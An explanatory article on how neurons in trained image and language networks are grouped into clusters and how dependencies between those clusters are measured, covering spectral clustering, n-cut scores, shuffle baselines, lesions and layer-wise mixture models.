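# Dependencies between clusters of neurons across the layers of trained neural networks

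## Neurons, clusters and what it means for one to depend on another

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine what the network does. Even a modest network has too many neurons to study one at a time, so researchers use algorithms to sort them into groups called clusters. Clusters in later layers process the output of clusters in earlier layers. One cluster depends on another to the extent that what it does, or its usefulness to the network, relies on the other. Much of the foundational work on measuring these dependencies dates from 2018 to 2023 and used small networks that classify images.

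### Layers, weights and activations

For any given input, each neuron has one number, its activation. In the first layer, the activations are the input itself, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. A neuron in a later layer multiplies each activation from the layer before by a weight (a number that belongs to the connection between the two neurons), adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. This function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with incoming activations 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and bias 0.3 has a total of 1 − 1 + 0.3, so its activation is 0.3. If the second incoming activation rises to 2, the total falls to −0.7 and the activation is zero. For a whole layer, the rule is h′ = σ(Wh + b), where h lists the activations of one layer, h′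 lists those of the next, W holds the weights, b holds the biases, and σ is the fixed function.

In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained MLPs with four hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each. Their main test was MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A network of that shape has about 400,000 weights, which is tiny by present standards. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, still contain an MLP block in every layer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

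A convolutional neural network (CNN) is laid out differently, to suit pictures. Its weights form small filters, often three by three, which slide across the picture and compute the same weighted sum at every position. A filter's results form a grid called a channel, where a high value marks a place where the filter's pattern occurs. All positions in a channel share the same weights, so researchers usually treat the channel as one unit. Here, "neuron" means either a channel in a CNN or a single unit in an MLP. The connection between two channels is a small grid of weights rather than a single number. Filan and colleagues added up the absolute values of these weights to get one strength per pair of channels. Their small CNN had three convolutional layers of 64 channels, so they clustered a graph of 192 neurons.

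Training starts from random weights, runs the network on many examples, and repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Experiments on clusters often vary three additions to this procedure:

- Pruning removes weak connections by fixing their weights at zero. Filan and colleagues kept training while they pruned, until 90% of the weights were gone.
- Dropout silences a random share of the neurons at each training step (half of them, in the same MLPs), which works against solutions that hinge on any one neuron.
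- Weight regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the error. An L1 penalty grows with the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them towards zero, while an L2 penalty grows with their squares and so bears hardest on the largest.

### Why study groups of neurons

The traditional complaint about single neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to two or more unrelated concepts and that altering them affects the network's behaviour on each. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a much-cited example of a neuron in an image model that fired for both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars.

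Researchers disagree about how bad this problem is. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reinterpreted the same neuron as a detector of pointy things, since it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann. In his essay, which thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a pole is one direction of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that plain MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks activations into pieces meant to be easier to read.

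So the case for studying groups can no longer rest on unreadable neurons alone, but there are other reasons to study them. In the Hindustan Times report, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind answered Cammarata that a neuron with a perfectly clear meaning may contribute to something quite different when it fires in combination with another. Neurons are also very numerous. GPT-2 XL, an early and now small language model, has 307,200, and a correct description of each would still leave a reader far from knowing how the model works. Treating the whole network as one object gives a record of inputs and outputs but very little about how it gets from one to the other.

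Clusters are larger than single neurons and smaller than the whole network. Filan and colleagues explain their appeal in engineering terms. An analyst can inspect the parts of a modular system separately, then combine what was learned into an account of the whole. This works only to the extent that the parts are separate. If a cluster's behaviour depends heavily on three others, an account of that cluster alone will be wrong or at least badly incomplete, and the analyst needs to know which three clusters it depends on.

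A cluster can span several layers, and the part in any one layer is called a layer cluster (also a "sub-module" or "subcluster"). A module is a cluster that has only weak connections to the rest of the network and does an identifiable job. Algorithms produce clusters from any network, even a random one, so further evidence is needed to call a cluster a module. A dependency map is a graph whose nodes are clusters and whose edges are measured dependencies. It resembles what interpretability researchers call a circuit, which Barez and colleagues define as a subgraph of the network's computation whose edges carry information between components. A circuit contains the components behind one particular behaviour, whereas a dependency map covers clusters regardless of what they do.

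### Three senses of dependence

Suppose X is a cluster in an early layer and Y is a cluster in a later one. "Y depends on X" can mean three things.

Dependence between two clusters can be structural, meaning that strong weights join them. This can be checked from the trained weights alone. Filan and colleagues define clusterability in this structural sense, without reference to data or activations.

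In the statistical sense, Y depends on X if their activations are related over a dataset, so that knowing what X is doing gives some information about what Y is doing. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) used covariance, the degree to which two activations rise and fall together from input to input, as one of their measures for pairs of neurons. Dependence in this sense is a property of the network and the dataset together, so it can change when the dataset changes, even if the weights stay the same.

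Dependence can also be causal, meaning that changing X changes Y or the network's output. The standard test is a lesion, which involves switching X off, usually by setting its activations to zero, and seeing how Y or the output changes.

Neuroscientists made the same distinctions much earlier. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, distinguish functional connectivity, the statistical dependence between two neural systems, from effective connectivity, the influence that one exerts over the other. They infer effective connectivity by fitting a model of hidden neural states to recordings. (In work on artificial networks, "functional" often refers instead to the job a cluster does.) In an artificial network, by contrast, anyone with the weights can record every activation and overwrite any of them. Béna and Goodman (2025),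 in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, give this as a reason to test ideas about brain modularity on artificial networks first.

### A toy network

A small network illustrates the three senses. It has three layers of four neurons, and each layer is split into two halves, A and B. The weight between two neurons in adjacent layers is 0.9 if both are in A or both are in B, and 0.1 otherwise. Biases are zero and inputs are positive, so ReLU changes nothing.

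The dependency map of this network has six nodes: A1 and B1 in the first layer, A2 and B2 in the second, and A3 and B3 in the third. Thick edges run from A1 to A2 to A3 and from B1 to B2 to B3. Thin edges run from A1 to B2, B1 to A2, A2 to B3 and B2 to A3. Each thick edge represents four weights of 0.9, totalling 3.6, and each thin edge represents four weights of 0.1, totalling 0.4. A2 therefore gets 90% of its incoming weight from A1 and 10% from B1. No edge joins the first layer to the third, because weights connect only neighbouring layers.

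Lesions give a matching picture. Set all four activations in the first layer to 1. Every neuron in the second layer then has activation 2, and every neuron in the third has activation 4. Now switch off A1:

| Layer cluster | Activation per neuron, intact | With A1 switched off | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 90% |
| B2 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 10% |
| A3 | 4.00 | 0.72 | 82% |
| B3 | 4.00 | 3.28 | 18% |

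The one-step losses equal the shares of weight. The separation is worse over two steps because A1 can affect B3 by two routes, through A2 and through B2. The effects of thin edges add up with depth, so a division that looks clean between neighbouring layers may be much less clean across the whole network.

Correlations also show this pattern if the totals of A1 and B1 vary independently and equally widely over the dataset. The total of A1 then has a correlation of 0.99 with the neurons of A2 and 0.11 with those of B2. But if A1 and B1 always have the same total, as might happen if both halves of every picture showed the same thing, the correlation between A1 and B2 rises to 1, even though the weights are unchanged and a lesion of A1 still reduces B2's activation by only a tenth.

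### How the three come apart

Each sense can hold when the other two fail.

In the *strong weights only* case, the two neurons of A2 have a bias of −10, and the first-layer activations range from 0 to 1. The largest total that can reach an A2 neuron is then 2 − 10 = −8, so ReLU holds it at zero on every input. The weights from A1 are still 0.9, but A2 never varies, so it has no statistical relation to anything, and switching off A1 doesn't change it. *Revealing directed effective connectivity of cortical neuronal networks from measurements* (2022) points out that in brains, too, some physical connections may go unused in a given pattern of activity.

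Neurons can have related activity without one affecting another. The appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three digits, i, j and k. Its three hidden neurons compute i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output gives them weights of 0, 1 and 0. If the digits are random and independent, the first neuron has a correlation of about 0.82 with the output and the third about 0.58, but switching off both would not change the output. They correlate with it only because they share inputs with the second neuron. *Critical elements for connectivity analysis of brain networks* (2019) warns more generally that a correlation between two nodes may be caused by a third.

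A neuron can have a causal effect on a later neuron even when the two are uncorrelated and the first has no strong outgoing weights. The effect still has to travel along a chain of nonzero weights. For example, let u and v be two first-layer neurons, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two second-layer neurons compute p = ReLU(0.1u + 0.1v) and q = ReLU(0.1u + 0.1v − 0.1), and the output is 10p − 20q. The output is 1 when exactly one of u and v is on, and 0 otherwise, so flipping u always flips the output. Yet u's outgoing weights are only 0.1, and it has no direct connection to the output. Its correlation with the output is also zero, because the output is 1 half the time whether u is on or off.

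A structural measure that multiplied weights along whole paths would include the 10 and the −20, and so would detect u. The statistical blind spot is harder to fix. Together, u and v determine the output completely, but neither alone gives any information about it, so any method that compares neurons two at a time will miss the dependence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own pairwise measures and leave it open, because measuring dependence between whole groups has its own problems, including sensitivity to group size.

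Statistical and causal dependence can differ in trained networks as well as contrived ones. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied the language model BERT using probes, small classifiers that read a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's activations. They removed such properties from the activations and measured the effect on BERT's predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

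Structure can mislead in a similar way. Béna and Goodman built networks from two densely wired blocks of 25 neurons, gave each block its own digit as input, and varied the number of links between the blocks. With about a tenth of the possible links in place, the blocks specialised only weakly in their own digits. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no links remained. The set-up was deliberately simple, and each block needed roughly one bit of information from the other, so the exact threshold may not apply to other networks. Still, blocks joined by a tenth of the possible links would look convincingly separate on a map of weights. Published methods differ in which of the three senses they measure, so two maps of the same network can disagree without either being wrong.

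## Dividing a whole network into clusters by its weights

Filan and colleagues used the trained weights to divide whole networks into clusters, rather than one layer at a time. Their 2021 paper extends an earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which covered only multilayer perceptrons. In both, they turned each network into a graph, divided the graph with spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, and checked whether the network divided better than one with the same weights randomly shuffled.

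### From network to graph

Each neuron becomes a node in a graph. Edges join only neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so 0.9 and −0.9 count the same. The graph is undirected, meaning that an edge doesn't record which neuron feeds the other. For an MLP, the nodes include the input pixels and the outputs. The graph leaves out biases and any neurons that have lost all their connections to pruning.

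For a CNN, the nodes are the channels of the convolutional layers, excluding the input and the final fully connected layers. The edge between two channels is weighted by the L1 norm, the sum of absolute weights described earlier. Filan and colleagues also tried the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and got much the same results.

Many CNNs use batch normalisation between layers, which divides each channel's values by their typical spread and multiplies them by a learned factor. A raw weight can therefore be a misleading measure of how strongly one channel drives another. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) correct for this by multiplying the weights by γ/√(σ² + ε), where σ is the channel's running standard deviation, γ is the learned factor and ε is a tiny constant. With γ = 1 and σ = 2, an edge weight of 0.6 becomes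 0.3. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer to a later one. Where a channel feeds several layers through these connections, Hod and colleagues treat it as several separate neurons.

### Scoring a division

The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a cluster is the sum of its neurons' degrees. Write W(X, rest) for the total weight of the edges that lead out of cluster X. For a division into k clusters, the normalised cut is

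n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k).

The toy network from the previous section has weights of 0.9 within each half and 0.1 between the halves. A neuron in the first or third layer has degree 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 2. A neuron in the second layer has connections on both sides, so its degree is 4. Cluster A contains two neurons from each layer, so its volume is 4 + 8 + 4 = 16, and cluster B has the same volume. The four thin edges between the halves each have a weight of 0.4, so the crossing weight is 1.6. The n-cut is 1.6/16 + 1.6/16 = 0.2.

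Suppose we pick one of the k clusters at random, then pick one of the connections attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the connection's weight. (A connection inside the cluster counts twice because both its ends are there.) Filan and colleagues show that the probability of picking a connection that leads out of the cluster is exactly n-cut/k. For the toy network it is 0.1, so roughly 10% of the connection weight crosses between clusters.

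Minimising only the crossing weight often splits a single node from the rest of the graph, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. The n-cut discourages this because all of a lone neuron's edges lead out of its cluster, so it adds 1 to the score, the most any cluster can add. The n-cut is also closely related to the modularity score Q, the other common measure of how well a graph divides. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) presents a known proof that optimising the n-cut is the same as optimising a version of Q that divides each cluster's contribution by its volume.

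An n-cut is hard to interpret without the number of clusters, k, because more weight falls between clusters by chance as k grows. If neurons were assigned at random to k clusters of equal volume, about 1 − 1/k of the weight would be between clusters, which is 75% for four clusters and 92% for twelve.

### Finding a good division

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for all but small graphs, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem. It assigns each neuron i a number f_i and sums w_ij(f_i − f_j)² over all connected pairs, where w_ij is the weight of the edge between i and j. The sum is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. In matrix form, it is fᵀLf, where L = D − A is the graph Laplacian, A is the matrix of edge weights, and D is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' degrees.

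If f could take only two values, one per cluster, then minimising this sum (with suitable scaling) would be the same as minimising the n-cut for two clusters. That is the hard version. If f can take any values, the solution is an eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian D⁻¹L. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue, and standard software finds eigenvectors quickly. The full procedure has three steps:

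1. Compute the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹L with the smallest eigenvalues.
2. Give each neuron k coordinates, namely its entries in those eigenvectors.
3. Group the resulting points with k-means, which places k centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

In the toy network, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, as in every graph, and its eigenvector is 1 for every neuron. The next eigenvalue is 0.2, and its eigenvector is 1 for every neuron in A and −1 for every neuron in B. Every neuron in A is therefore at the point (1, 1) and every neuron in B is at (1, −1), so k-means easily separates the two groups.

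Trained networks are much messier, and von Luxburg warns that the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find a division close to the best one. Her example is a graph shaped like a ladder with some of the rungs missing. The best division cuts across the two rails, but a close relative of this algorithm cuts lengthwise through all the remaining rungs. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) also says it is unclear how close the method gets to the true minimum. The algorithm's n-cut is therefore an upper limit on the lowest possible one. A low n-cut is good evidence that a network divides well, but the algorithm might also return a high n-cut for such a network if it misses a better division.

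### The shuffle baseline

Even a random network has some weights that happen to be larger than others, and a clustering algorithm will exploit them. Pruning makes this easier by leaving fewer connections to cut. To allow for both effects, the team randomly rearranged the weights within each layer of a trained network, clustered the result, and repeated this many times. The shuffled networks have the same weights as the original, including the same number of zeros, but in different places. (For CNNs, the team shuffled the edges of the graph.)

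Filan and colleagues call a network absolutely clusterable to the extent that its n-cut is low, and relatively clusterable to the extent that its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffles. The 2020 experiments used four clusters and 320 shuffles per network. The team trained ten MLPs per condition, with the same four hidden layers as before, on images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles, here shrunk and turned grey). They trained each network for 20 passes through the data and then pruned it over another 20 (40 for CIFAR-10).

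| Training images | Dropout | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Weight crossing, trained and shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.000 | 2.042 | 50%, 51% | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.840 | 2.039 | 46%, 51% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.880 | 1.992 | 47%, 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.726 | 2.013 | 43%, 50% | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.001 | 52%, 50% | 1 of 10 |
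| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.840 | 1.997 | 46%, 50% | 9 of 10 |

Networks with fresh random weights scored between 2.3 and 2.45, so around 60% of their weight crossed between clusters. Most of the drop from these scores to those of the trained networks also appears in the shuffled networks, so it comes from sparsity and the spread of weight sizes rather than from where training put the weights. The remaining drop is small but consistent, at least for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The exception is CIFAR-10 without dropout, where five of the ten networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. They were also poor classifiers, with 42% accuracy on new images, but the networks with dropout were no more accurate, and nine of them were more clusterable than all of their shuffles.

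### Which connections survive, and how large they are

A pruned network's score could depend on the pattern of surviving connections, the sizes of their weights, or both. So the team made a second set of shuffles that rearranged only the nonzero weights and kept the pattern of connections fixed.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports that its representative networks were more clusterable than the pattern of their pruned connections alone would predict, but its full tables support this less strongly. All ten Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than all 320 of their ordinary shuffles. None of them was more clusterable than all 320 of its pattern-preserving shuffles, whereas seven of the ten networks trained with dropout were. The dropout networks had an average n-cut of 1.73, compared with 1.79 for their pattern-preserving shuffles and 2.01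 for their ordinary shuffles, so the pattern alone accounts for about three-quarters of their advantage over the ordinary shuffles.

Ordinary shuffles also even out differences between neurons. If a few neurons in a trained layer have strong connections to almost everything, a shuffle will spread those weights over the whole layer, and the n-cut may change for reasons that have little to do with clusters. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, scoring networks with feedback connections against a null model that keeps each neuron's total incoming and outgoing weight. The pattern-preserving shuffles only partly preserve the differences between neurons, since they keep each neuron's number of connections but not their total strength.

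### Dropout

Dropout made clusters more distinct, lowering the n-cut on all three sets of images, with hardly any overlap between networks trained with and without it. This surprised the team. Dropout discourages reliance on single neurons, so one might expect it to spread connections more evenly and make clusters less distinct. Lange and colleagues also found that dropout greatly increased modularity when they clustered neurons by activity and by effect on the output rather than by raw weights, so the effect isn't specific to the n-cut.

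The 2020 paper left the cause open, but *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) suggests one. Its nonlinear networks developed modular connections when training added noise that grew with a neuron's activation, but not when the noise stayed the same size. Dropout resembles the first kind of noise, because silencing a strongly active neuron disturbs the next layer more than silencing a weakly active one. This comparison does not test whether dropout has the same effect.

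### Does clustering come from learning?

Repeated weight updates might push any network towards clusters, whatever it learns. To test this, the team trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks' accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing, and they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. At k = 4 and without dropout, the n-cut was 2.093 after pruning, against 2.081 for the shuffles. Training for 1,000 passes instead of 20 made little difference, although one network in ten without dropout and three in ten with it were more clusterable than all their shuffles.

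When the team cut the dataset to 3,000 random images, the ten networks without dropout could memorise every label, and all ten beat all their shuffles. Most of the ten networks with dropout failed to memorise the images, and only three of the ten beat all their shuffles.

Networks become more clusterable as they learn, even when they only memorise. The networks that memorised random labels had an average n-cut of 1.880, the same as networks trained on Fashion-MNIST without dropout. Random labels have no subtasks to divide among clusters, so a network can have a lower n-cut than shuffled versions of itself without containing anything like a division of labour. The n-cut alone therefore can't identify modules. The team's lesion experiments were a first attempt to get evidence about the clusters' function.

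### Tasks that come in parts

In the 2021 experiments, Filan and colleagues looked for a division of labour by designing tasks that would encourage one. The figures from here on are for twelve clusters, usually with five networks per condition and 50 shuffles per network.

In the "halves" datasets, each image contains two narrowed digits side by side. In the "same" version, both digits belong to one class, and the network must identify that class. In the "different" version, the digits are independent, and the answer is the last digit of their sum. A network could handle the "different" version by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end, so the team predicted that networks trained on it would be more clusterable than those trained on the "same" version.

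The prediction held for pruned MNIST networks. The share of weight crossing between clusters was 0.9 percentage points lower than in the shuffled networks for the same version and 6.0 points lower for the different version. With Fashion-MNIST images instead of digits, the gap was only slightly larger for the different version (3.4 points) than for the same version (2.9 points), and the networks for the different version were slightly less clusterable in absolute terms.

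The other tasks gave equally uneven results. The clearest success was an MLP that computed 512 polynomials of the same two numbers. The polynomials are all sums of the same few terms, such as x²y, so a network can compute each term separately and then add them up. After pruning, 67% of the weight crossed between clusters, compared with 78% in the shuffles. Training a network on two unrelated kinds of image did not reliably improve clustering. Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with pictures of vertical lines, and the resulting networks scored between those trained on either kind alone. In the 2020 experiments, a mixture of MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave lower n-cuts than either dataset alone. The artificial line images may explain the difference, but these results give only inconsistent support to the idea that separate kinds of input produce separate clusters.

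### Convolutional networks

The MLP results only partly held for CNNs. This table shows selected results from 2021, all at k = 12. VGG, ResNet and Inception are families of large image-recognition networks, and ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs.

| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Weight crossing, trained and shuffled | Result against shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
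| MLP, MNIST, pruned | 8.880 | 9.183 | 74.0%, 76.5% | 5 of 5 below all 50 |
| MLP, MNIST, pruned, dropout | 8.350 | 9.247 | 69.6%, 77.1% | 5 of 5 below all 50 |
| Small CNN, MNIST, pruned | 10.462 | 10.034 | 87.2%, 83.6% | 0 of 5 below all 50 |
| Small CNN, MNIST, pruned, dropout | 10.267 | 10.073 | 85.6%, 83.9% | 0 of 5 below all 50 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.133 | 3.603 | 67.8%, 30.0% | 0 of 5 below all 50 |
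| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, dropout | 6.341 | 7.977 | 52.8%, 66.5% | 5 of 5 below all 50 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.800 | 8.213 | 65.0%, 68.4% | Below all 100 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34.4%, 34.9% | Below all 100 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.906 | 2.938 | 24.2%, 24.5% | Below 99 of 100 |

The small CNN was less clusterable than its shuffles after pruning, with or without dropout. With an L2 penalty, it was far more clusterable than its shuffles before pruning (8.050 against 10.252 on MNIST) but less clusterable than them after pruning (10.754 against 9.764). Filan and colleagues call the effects of L1 and L2 penalties irregular, and it is hard to draw a firmer conclusion.

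For CNNs the team replaced the halves datasets with "stack" datasets, which put the two images in separate input channels. Placing images side by side would not encourage channels to specialise, because the same filter is applied at every position. Networks for the different version were slightly more clusterable than those for the same version, but after pruning none of them was more clusterable than all of its shuffles.

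VGG on CIFAR-10 had both the largest advantage over its shuffles in the table and the strangest failure. With dropout and pruning, its crossing weight was almost 14 points below that of the shuffles. Pruning, unlike dropout, is not standard for such networks, and without it the advantage disappeared. Without dropout, the shuffles had an extremely low n-cut of 3.6, possibly because a few weights were very large. Shuffling scatters these weights at random, so each one can join two channels into a tiny cluster with few other connections. In the trained network, the large weights may all connect to the same few channels. Such shuffles are an odd baseline, because they can have neater clusters than the trained network for reasons unrelated to what it learned.

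The ImageNet networks are the closest of these to practical systems, and the team took their pretrained weights from a public package. All six had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles. But some of the differences are tiny. In ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, the crossing weight is half a percentage point or less below that of the shuffles. Their low n-cuts come almost entirely from features that the shuffles share, such as the architecture, and Filan and colleagues attribute Inception's to its modular design. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) describes image networks up to this scale as often "highly clusterable". That description fits the consistency of the results better than the size of the differences.

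### What a low n-cut does and doesn't establish

Networks that divide into clusters better than their shuffled versions can still be far from modular. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls its networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In the best condition in its main results, 43% of the connection weight still crossed between clusters, compared with 10% in the toy network. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) also found highly enmeshed clusters in networks not trained to be modular.

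Detached groups of neurons can cause the opposite error. Under L2 regularisation, some MLPs had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups had almost no connection to the rest of the network. Spectral clustering returns such groups as clusters, as von Luxburg notes, and they score almost perfectly even if most of the network has no clear clusters. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. Their reason was sensible, but this selects networks by the quantity being studied, so the L2 averages for MLPs are less trustworthy than the others.

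The graph also omits much of what determines a network's behaviour, including biases and the signs of weights. In the previous section, a bias of −10 kept the neurons of A2 at zero on every input, yet that network has the same graph and n-cut as the working one. If two active neurons always have equal activations and feed a third with weights of 0.9 and −0.9, their effects cancel, but the graph still has two strong edges.

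Another problem is that networks with different weighted graphs can compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the network's output unchanged because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the whole family of networks that this rescaling can produce. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) extends the point to some other common activation functions, including leaky ReLU.

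Rescaling does change the n-cut. Setting c = 10 for a single neuron in A2 of the toy network raises the n-cut of the division into A and B from 0.20 to 0.25. Rescaling can also make a network look more cleanly divided. If a neuron gets most of its input from outside its cluster and sends its output to neurons inside, shrinking its incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing ones makes it seem to fit its cluster better, although the computation has not changed.

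When Filan and colleagues tried training networks to have a low n-cut, they recognised that training could lower it by rescaling weights without changing what the network computes. They therefore fixed the combined size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias. They describe no such step for ordinary networks, so those networks' scores depend partly on how training happened to distribute scale between layers. Shuffling doesn't remove this dependence, because the shuffles start from the same arbitrarily scaled weights.

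### Clusters that follow the layers

The analyst chooses the number of clusters. Results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were similar with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters. With two clusters, however, no network trained on either dataset beat all its shuffles, while nine out of ten CIFAR-10 networks did, with or without dropout.

Two clusters are probably too few to do anything but split the network by depth, which would explain the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results. An MLP of this shape has about 200,000 weights between the input and the first hidden layer, and 65,536 between the first and second hidden layers. If weights are equally strong on average in every layer, cutting between those two hidden layers gives an n-cut of about 0.34, close to the trained networks' scores of 0.31 to 0.33. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change the total weight between one layer and the next, so this cut would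 score about the same in trained and shuffled networks, as the team found.

Depth also matters when a network is divided into more clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports the make-up of one Fashion-MNIST network divided into ten. Four clusters together held 94% of the first hidden layer and had no neurons in the third or fourth. The largest cluster held 46%, 53% and 41% of the second, third and fourth layers, but less than 2% of the first. In the toy network, by contrast, A and B run side by side through every layer. How clusters are spread across layers also affects what a dependency map can show, because when two clusters occupy successive layers, the later one inevitably depends heavily on the earlier one for its input.

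Hod and colleagues give a related reason for looking at layers separately: layers at different depths tend to represent different things. They cut each cluster at the layer boundaries and compared the resulting layer clusters with random groups of neurons from the same layer. As an alternative, they clustered each layer by itself, using only its connections to adjacent layers.

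## Clustering each layer and summarising the connections between layers

Clustering each layer separately prevents clusters from simply reflecting depth in the network, as some of the whole-network clusters did. But neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other, so researchers need another basis for grouping them. They also need a way to decide which groups in one layer feed which groups in the next.

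### Why ordinary community detection fits badly

Network scientists call clusters "communities", and most of their algorithms look for groups with many links between members and few to the rest of the network. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, point out that this approach suits a network of friends but not a layered neural network, where two neurons in the same layer can be related only through their neighbours in other layers.

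The usual score for a division of a network into clusters is Q, the share of connection weight inside clusters minus the share expected by chance. Q can rank a good division into layer clusters below no division at all. The toy network from the earlier sections has weights of 0.9 within each half and 0.1 between the halves, and its six layer clusters, A1 to B3, describe it perfectly. But no weight lies inside any of these clusters, and the share expected by chance is 0.19, so Q is −0.19. Putting all twelve neurons in one cluster gives a Q of 0.

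Dividing the network into A and B across all three layers gives a Q of 0.4, so the score still has some use for clusters that span layers. Its chance baseline is still wrong, because it treats every pair of neurons as a possible connection. It assigns the two neurons of A2 an expected weight of 0.5, although they can't be connected. *Refinement for community structures of bipartite networks* (2021) describes the same fault in bipartite networks, which have two kinds of node and links only between nodes of different kinds. The impossible links add meaningless negative terms to Q. Barber (2007), in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, had already defined a baseline for such networks. It suits a pair of adjacent layers, but in a deeper network it would still treat some impossible links as possible, such as those between the first layer and the fourth.

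Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) ran into these problems in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* when they applied the Louvain algorithm, a popular method that searches for a high Q, to small MLPs that steer an agent around a grid. The algorithm split clusters that visibly ran through the whole network, and it formed groups around inputs that feed many neurons. Their corrected version leaves out the input layer at first, then adds each input to the cluster it connects to most strongly. Finally, it merges neighbouring clusters for as long as this improves a score based on isolation (the share of a cluster's weight that stays inside it) and agreement with clusters of correlated neurons. Merging raised average isolation by 16.8%.

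### Grouping neurons with similar connections

Watanabe and colleagues instead grouped neurons that receive connections from and send connections to the same places, whether or not the neurons are connected to each other. They built on a method from Newman and Leicht's *Mixture models and exploratory analysis in networks*, which sorts the nodes of any network into classes with similar patterns of connection.

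The method first converts each weight to 1 if its absolute value is at least a threshold ξ, and to 0 otherwise. This discards the weights' signs and any differences in size among the weights set to 1. For the layer under study, a table A then records which neurons in the previous layer connect to which neurons in this one, and a table B does the same for connections to the next layer.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the layer's neurons as coming from a fixed number of clusters. The model has three sets of numbers:

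- π_c is the share of the layer's neurons that belong to cluster c.
- τ_ci is the probability that a connection into cluster c comes from neuron i in the previous layer.
- τ′_cj is the probability that a connection out of cluster c goes to neuron j in the next layer.

Nobody knows these numbers or the clusters in advance, so the team estimated both with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two updates. One takes the current π, τ and τ′ and computes the probability q_kc that neuron k belongs to cluster c:

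q_kc = π_c × ∏_i τ_ci^(A_ik) × ∏_j τ′_cj^(B_kj), divided by the sum of the same expression over all clusters.

The other takes these probabilities and re-estimates the model:

π_c = the average of q_kc over the layer's neurons,

τ_ci = Σ_k q_kc A_ik / Σ_k Σ_i q_kc A_ik,

and τ′_cj follows in the same way from B.

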